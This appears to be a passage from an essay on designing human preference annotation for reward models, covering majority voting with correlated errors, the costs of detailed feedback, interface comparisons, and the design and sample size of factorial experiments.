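The gain from voting also depends on the annotators' starting accuracy, which is uncertain. Wu's participants matched the labels in the same dataset, HH-RLHF, 56.1% of the time. A majority vote of three would raise that to only 59.1%, because voting helps little when annotators are close to guessing.

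### When annotators make the same mistakes

Suppose half the comparisons are easy, and annotators get 80% of them right. The other half contain a trap, such as a confident false claim, and annotators get only 43.2% right. Average accuracy is still 61.6%, but a vote of three now raises it only to 64.7%, which is less than DxHF achieved with one label. Voting increases accuracy on the easy comparisons but reduces it on the hard ones. With very many votes, the easy half would all be right and the hard half all wrong, so average accuracy would fall to 50%.

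*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper about combining unreliable problem-solvers, shows that voting still converges on the truth if shared influences never push the voters below chance. It just takes more votes. If γ is the correlation between two voters' chances of being right on the same item, then

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten independent ones. In the example with traps, γ is about 0.14, so three voters count as 2.3 independent ones.

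Real annotators probably share errors, which would explain why voting helped less than expected in OpenAI's project on Reddit summaries. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* also says that noise in preference data depends on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts.

This favours better layouts over more votes, at least in principle. If most readers miss a contradiction between two responses, a layout that puts the conflicting claims side by side could help all of them notice it, while extra votes from the same screen would only repeat the mistake.

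### When many cheap labels still win

A developer training a reward model doesn't need every label to be right, because the model can average out random errors across comparisons. Labeling new comparisons may therefore be better than relabeling old ones. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) illustrates the choice with a fixed budget of 12,000 labels, which can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times.

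As a rough rule, the information in a label grows with the square of how far its accuracy is from 50%. The table applies this rule to 200 hours of work, assuming that an ordinary comparison takes a minute and that errors are random.

| How to spend 200 hours | Comparisons labelled | Accuracy | Information, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layout, one label each | 12,000 | 61.6% | 1.00 |
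| Ordinary layout, majority of three | 4,000 | 67.1% | 0.72 |
| DxHF, one label each | 9,231 | 66.3% | 1.52 |

Majority voting comes last because it ignores the difference between a 3–0 vote and a 2–1 vote. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) similarly found that deciding which of two models was better required less labelling when one random worker compared each pair of outputs than when several did.

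By the same rule, one DxHF label is worth about two ordinary ones, so using DxHF is better than collecting more ordinary labels only when an ordinary comparison takes more than about 18 seconds.

Both options may improve the reward model only slightly. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* cites an estimate that doubling the Reddit summary data raised reward-model accuracy by only 1.1%. In the paper's own tests, the SafeRLHF dataset benefited most from extra labels, with an average gain of 2.4–4.7% per doubling. If better labels act like more labels, 52% more information would improve accuracy by less than doubling the data would.

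Recent tests also confirm that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used simulated noise to change 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the same trend as the data grew, though the researchers suspect that with noisy labels, more comparisons are needed to see the trend clearly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some training labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. Accuracy fell more on reasoning and difficult chat questions, which suggests that careful labels are worth more there.

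A developer can therefore use the ordinary screen for most comparisons and the slower layout for the difficult ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats data collection as this kind of design problem, in which the developer chooses comparisons and annotators to learn as much as possible from a limited budget.

### Paying for more detailed feedback

A developer can ask annotators for more detail in each label instead of asking for more labels. *Comparison of Text-Based Inputs for Human-in-the-Loop Feedback in Vision–Language Models* (Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues, University of Florida, 2026) measured both the effort this takes and the accuracy of models trained on the more detailed labels.

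Participants watched short videos and checked a description of each, such as "A person puts a pile of clothes on the floor". Half of the descriptions were correct. Each person used one of four methods throughout: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing freely. They had 30 minutes to check up to 100 clips. After excluding 13 people with low scores, the researchers analysed results from 136 people, who had a median age of 20 and took part for extra credit.

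Answering yes or no was fastest, followed by selecting words. Replacing words and writing free text took longest, and their times did not differ significantly overall. Free text had the highest quality score, which measured how many parts of the description a person handled correctly. But this score favoured free text, because people could earn extra points for adding correct details, while a yes-or-no answer scored only 0 or 1.

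The ranking also changed during the session. In the last 25 trials, people who wrote freely worked faster, and their quality score fell below the scores for selecting and replacing words. Shahriari and colleagues suspect fatigue, but the time limit may also have made people hurry. A test with only 25 clips would not have shown the drop.

The researchers then trained two models that process video and text to judge whether a description was accurate.

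| Feedback used in training | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong words selected | 80% | 57% |
| Wrong words replaced | 84% | 68% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% |

Free text produced the most accurate models, but yes-or-no answers came surprisingly close and took little effort. Marking which words were wrong took longer than answering yes or no and had no clear benefit.

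These accuracies are rough because the test set contained only ten clips. The prompts also included the participant's feedback. If the test prompts did too, a model given yes-or-no feedback could score well by repeating the participant's answer. The researchers gave every method the same clips rather than the same amount of annotator time. Someone could answer yes or no for several clips in the time it takes to write one correction, so a comparison with equal annotator time might favour yes-or-no feedback.

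Shahriari and colleagues also tried to get detailed feedback from the simpler answers by having a language model turn them into sentences. This raised Video-LLaVA's accuracy from 68% to 82% when annotators had replaced words in the description. It cut accuracy from 65% to 26% when they had only answered yes or no, because the interface hadn't asked what was wrong with the description and the language model had to guess.

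The annotators checked one description rather than choosing between two responses, so the percentages don't carry over to preference labels, but the question of cost still applies. An ordinary reward model learns only from the choice between A and B, so highlights and written reasons are worth collecting only if producing them improves the annotator's choice or the developer changes the training method to use them.

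### Why a bundle of features is hard to interpret

Each group in the Florida study used a different method for the same task, but other studies change several parts of the screen at once. *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* compared two MTurk interfaces in 2023, mainly to see whether a well-run crowdsourcing project could match GPT-4. Workers sorted 3,177 pieces of text from 200 scientific abstracts into five categories, such as background, method and finding. Each piece received 20 labels through each interface, and a biomedical expert supplied the reference answers.

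One of the researchers, with no experience designing MTurk tasks, built the basic interface. A crowdsourcing expert had designed the advanced one for an earlier project. It had a time lock to prevent hasty submissions, a colour-coded overview of the labels, and visual feedback when workers clicked a button.

The researchers combined the 20 labels in eight ways, including majority voting, one-coin Dawid-Skene (which estimates a single accuracy for each worker), and MACE (which estimates how likely each worker is to be spamming). The table shows the accuracy of the combined labels, first with all workers and then without those the researchers removed for poor work.

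| Method | Basic, all | Advanced, all | Basic, after removals | Advanced, after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 47.7% | 44.2% | 52.2% | 49.0% |
| One-coin Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 51.7% | 67.1% | 81.5% |
| MACE | 67.5% | 79.8% | 67.5% | 80.7% |
| Average of all eight methods | 56.0% | 54.6% | 58.3% | 63.1% |

The basic interface did better than the advanced one with majority voting but worse with MACE. With one-coin Dawid-Skene, which interface did better depended on whether the researchers had removed the poor workers. The choice of aggregation method thus mattered at least as much as the choice of interface. Majority voting did badly even with 20 labels per item, because most workers were only 20–30% accurate.

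We can't tell from the 81.5% whether the time lock helped. The lock might have helped while the colours did nothing, or the colours might have helped enough to hide harm from the lock. The two designers may also have made other choices that nobody listed as features. Workers in both groups had to pass a qualification task on the basic interface, so only the basic group had practised on the interface it later used. After each of the four batches, the researchers also removed workers who performed poorly, so the two groups could have come to differ in skill. By the end, 134 of 216 workers remained in the basic group and 129 of 199 in the advanced group.

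### Switching features on and off independently

A factorial experiment avoids this problem by testing every combination of features. Three features that can each be on or off produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the screen, and the software randomly assigns each annotator to one.

| Feature | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The submit button stays locked for as long as it takes to read the new text at 400 words a minute | The submit button works at once |
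| Guidelines | A panel beside the responses always shows the rules | A button opens the same rules |
| Single-item display | One comparison per screen | Five short comparisons in a list |

Small details can spoil the design. On the list, the lock has to last long enough to read all five comparisons, or the delay would be weaker there. Where the panel is off, the screen should leave its space blank, or the responses would be wider and perhaps easier to read. All eight groups should have the same comparisons, training and hourly pay, and the researchers should not remove anyone partway through.

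To estimate the effect of the delay, the researchers subtract the average accuracy of the four versions without it from that of the four with it. The panel and the list appear equally often in both groups, so their average effects cancel out. The researchers use the same labels to estimate the effects of the guidelines and the single-item display.

The design can also show whether features affect each other. For example, a delay might help more when the guidelines are visible, because annotators can read them while they wait. But an estimate of such an interaction is half as precise as an estimate of one feature's average effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many people.

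Accuracy alone could make a harmful design look good, so the researchers should record several outcomes:

- Label accuracy against expert answers, and self-consistency on hidden repeats.
- The first and final answer to each comparison.
- Total paid time per label, including any enforced wait.
- Abandonment in each of the eight groups, along with the labels people gave before they left, since losing careless annotators can look like an improvement.
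- The performance of reward models trained on the labels.

To measure the last outcome, the researchers could train one reward model on the labels from the four versions with the delay and another on the rest, then do the same for the other two features. They should compare the models once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal annotator time, using expert labels collected separately. Because damage from wrong labels may not show up in accuracy, as Wu found, they should also measure reward gaps and the quality of the responses each model picks from a large set. They should also track the correlation between reward and response length, which in Wu's smaller model rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed.

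### How many annotators the experiment needs

Suppose a feature raises accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%, as DxHF did. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If every label is independent, the number needed in each group is

labels per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. This gives about 1,630 labels per group.

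Labels from the same person are correlated, because careful people tend to get more of their labels right than careless people do. If each person gives m labels, and the correctness of any two of them has correlation ρ, the required number of labels grows by the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, the same expression that reduced the effective number of voters. With ten labels per person and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, so each group needs about 2,370 labels, or 237 people.

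In the factorial experiment, a "group" means everyone with a given feature on or everyone with it off. Each group needs 237 people, which comes to about 60 for each of the eight versions, or 480 in all. Three separate experiments would need 1,422. Keeping the chance of any false alarm across the three features at 5% requires a stricter threshold for each feature and about 316 people per group.

Asking each person for more labels means recruiting fewer people but collecting more labels in total. With 50 labels per person, each group needs only 113 people but about 5,640 labels. However many labels each person gives, each group needs at least about 82 people. The correlation of 0.05 is also an assumption. If a pilot study found 0.15 instead, the experiment would need 384 people per group with ten labels each.

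The formula doesn't account for differences between comparisons, so the researchers should spread the labels over several hundred comparisons rather than the ten used in the DxHF experiment.

Even these numbers would be too small for a good comparison of reward models. This experiment would produce about 4,800 labels in total, split between the models being compared. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports training sets of 16,000 pairs for the *WebGPT* reward model and 64,000 for the Reddit summaries model.

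The true effect may also be smaller than 4.7 points. Shi and colleagues had 800 labels per layout. If all the labels were independent, that would give only about an even chance of detecting a 4.7-point gain. Each person used both layouts, which may have improved those odds, but significant results from low-powered studies tend to overstate the effect. Detecting a gain half as large would take about four times as many people.
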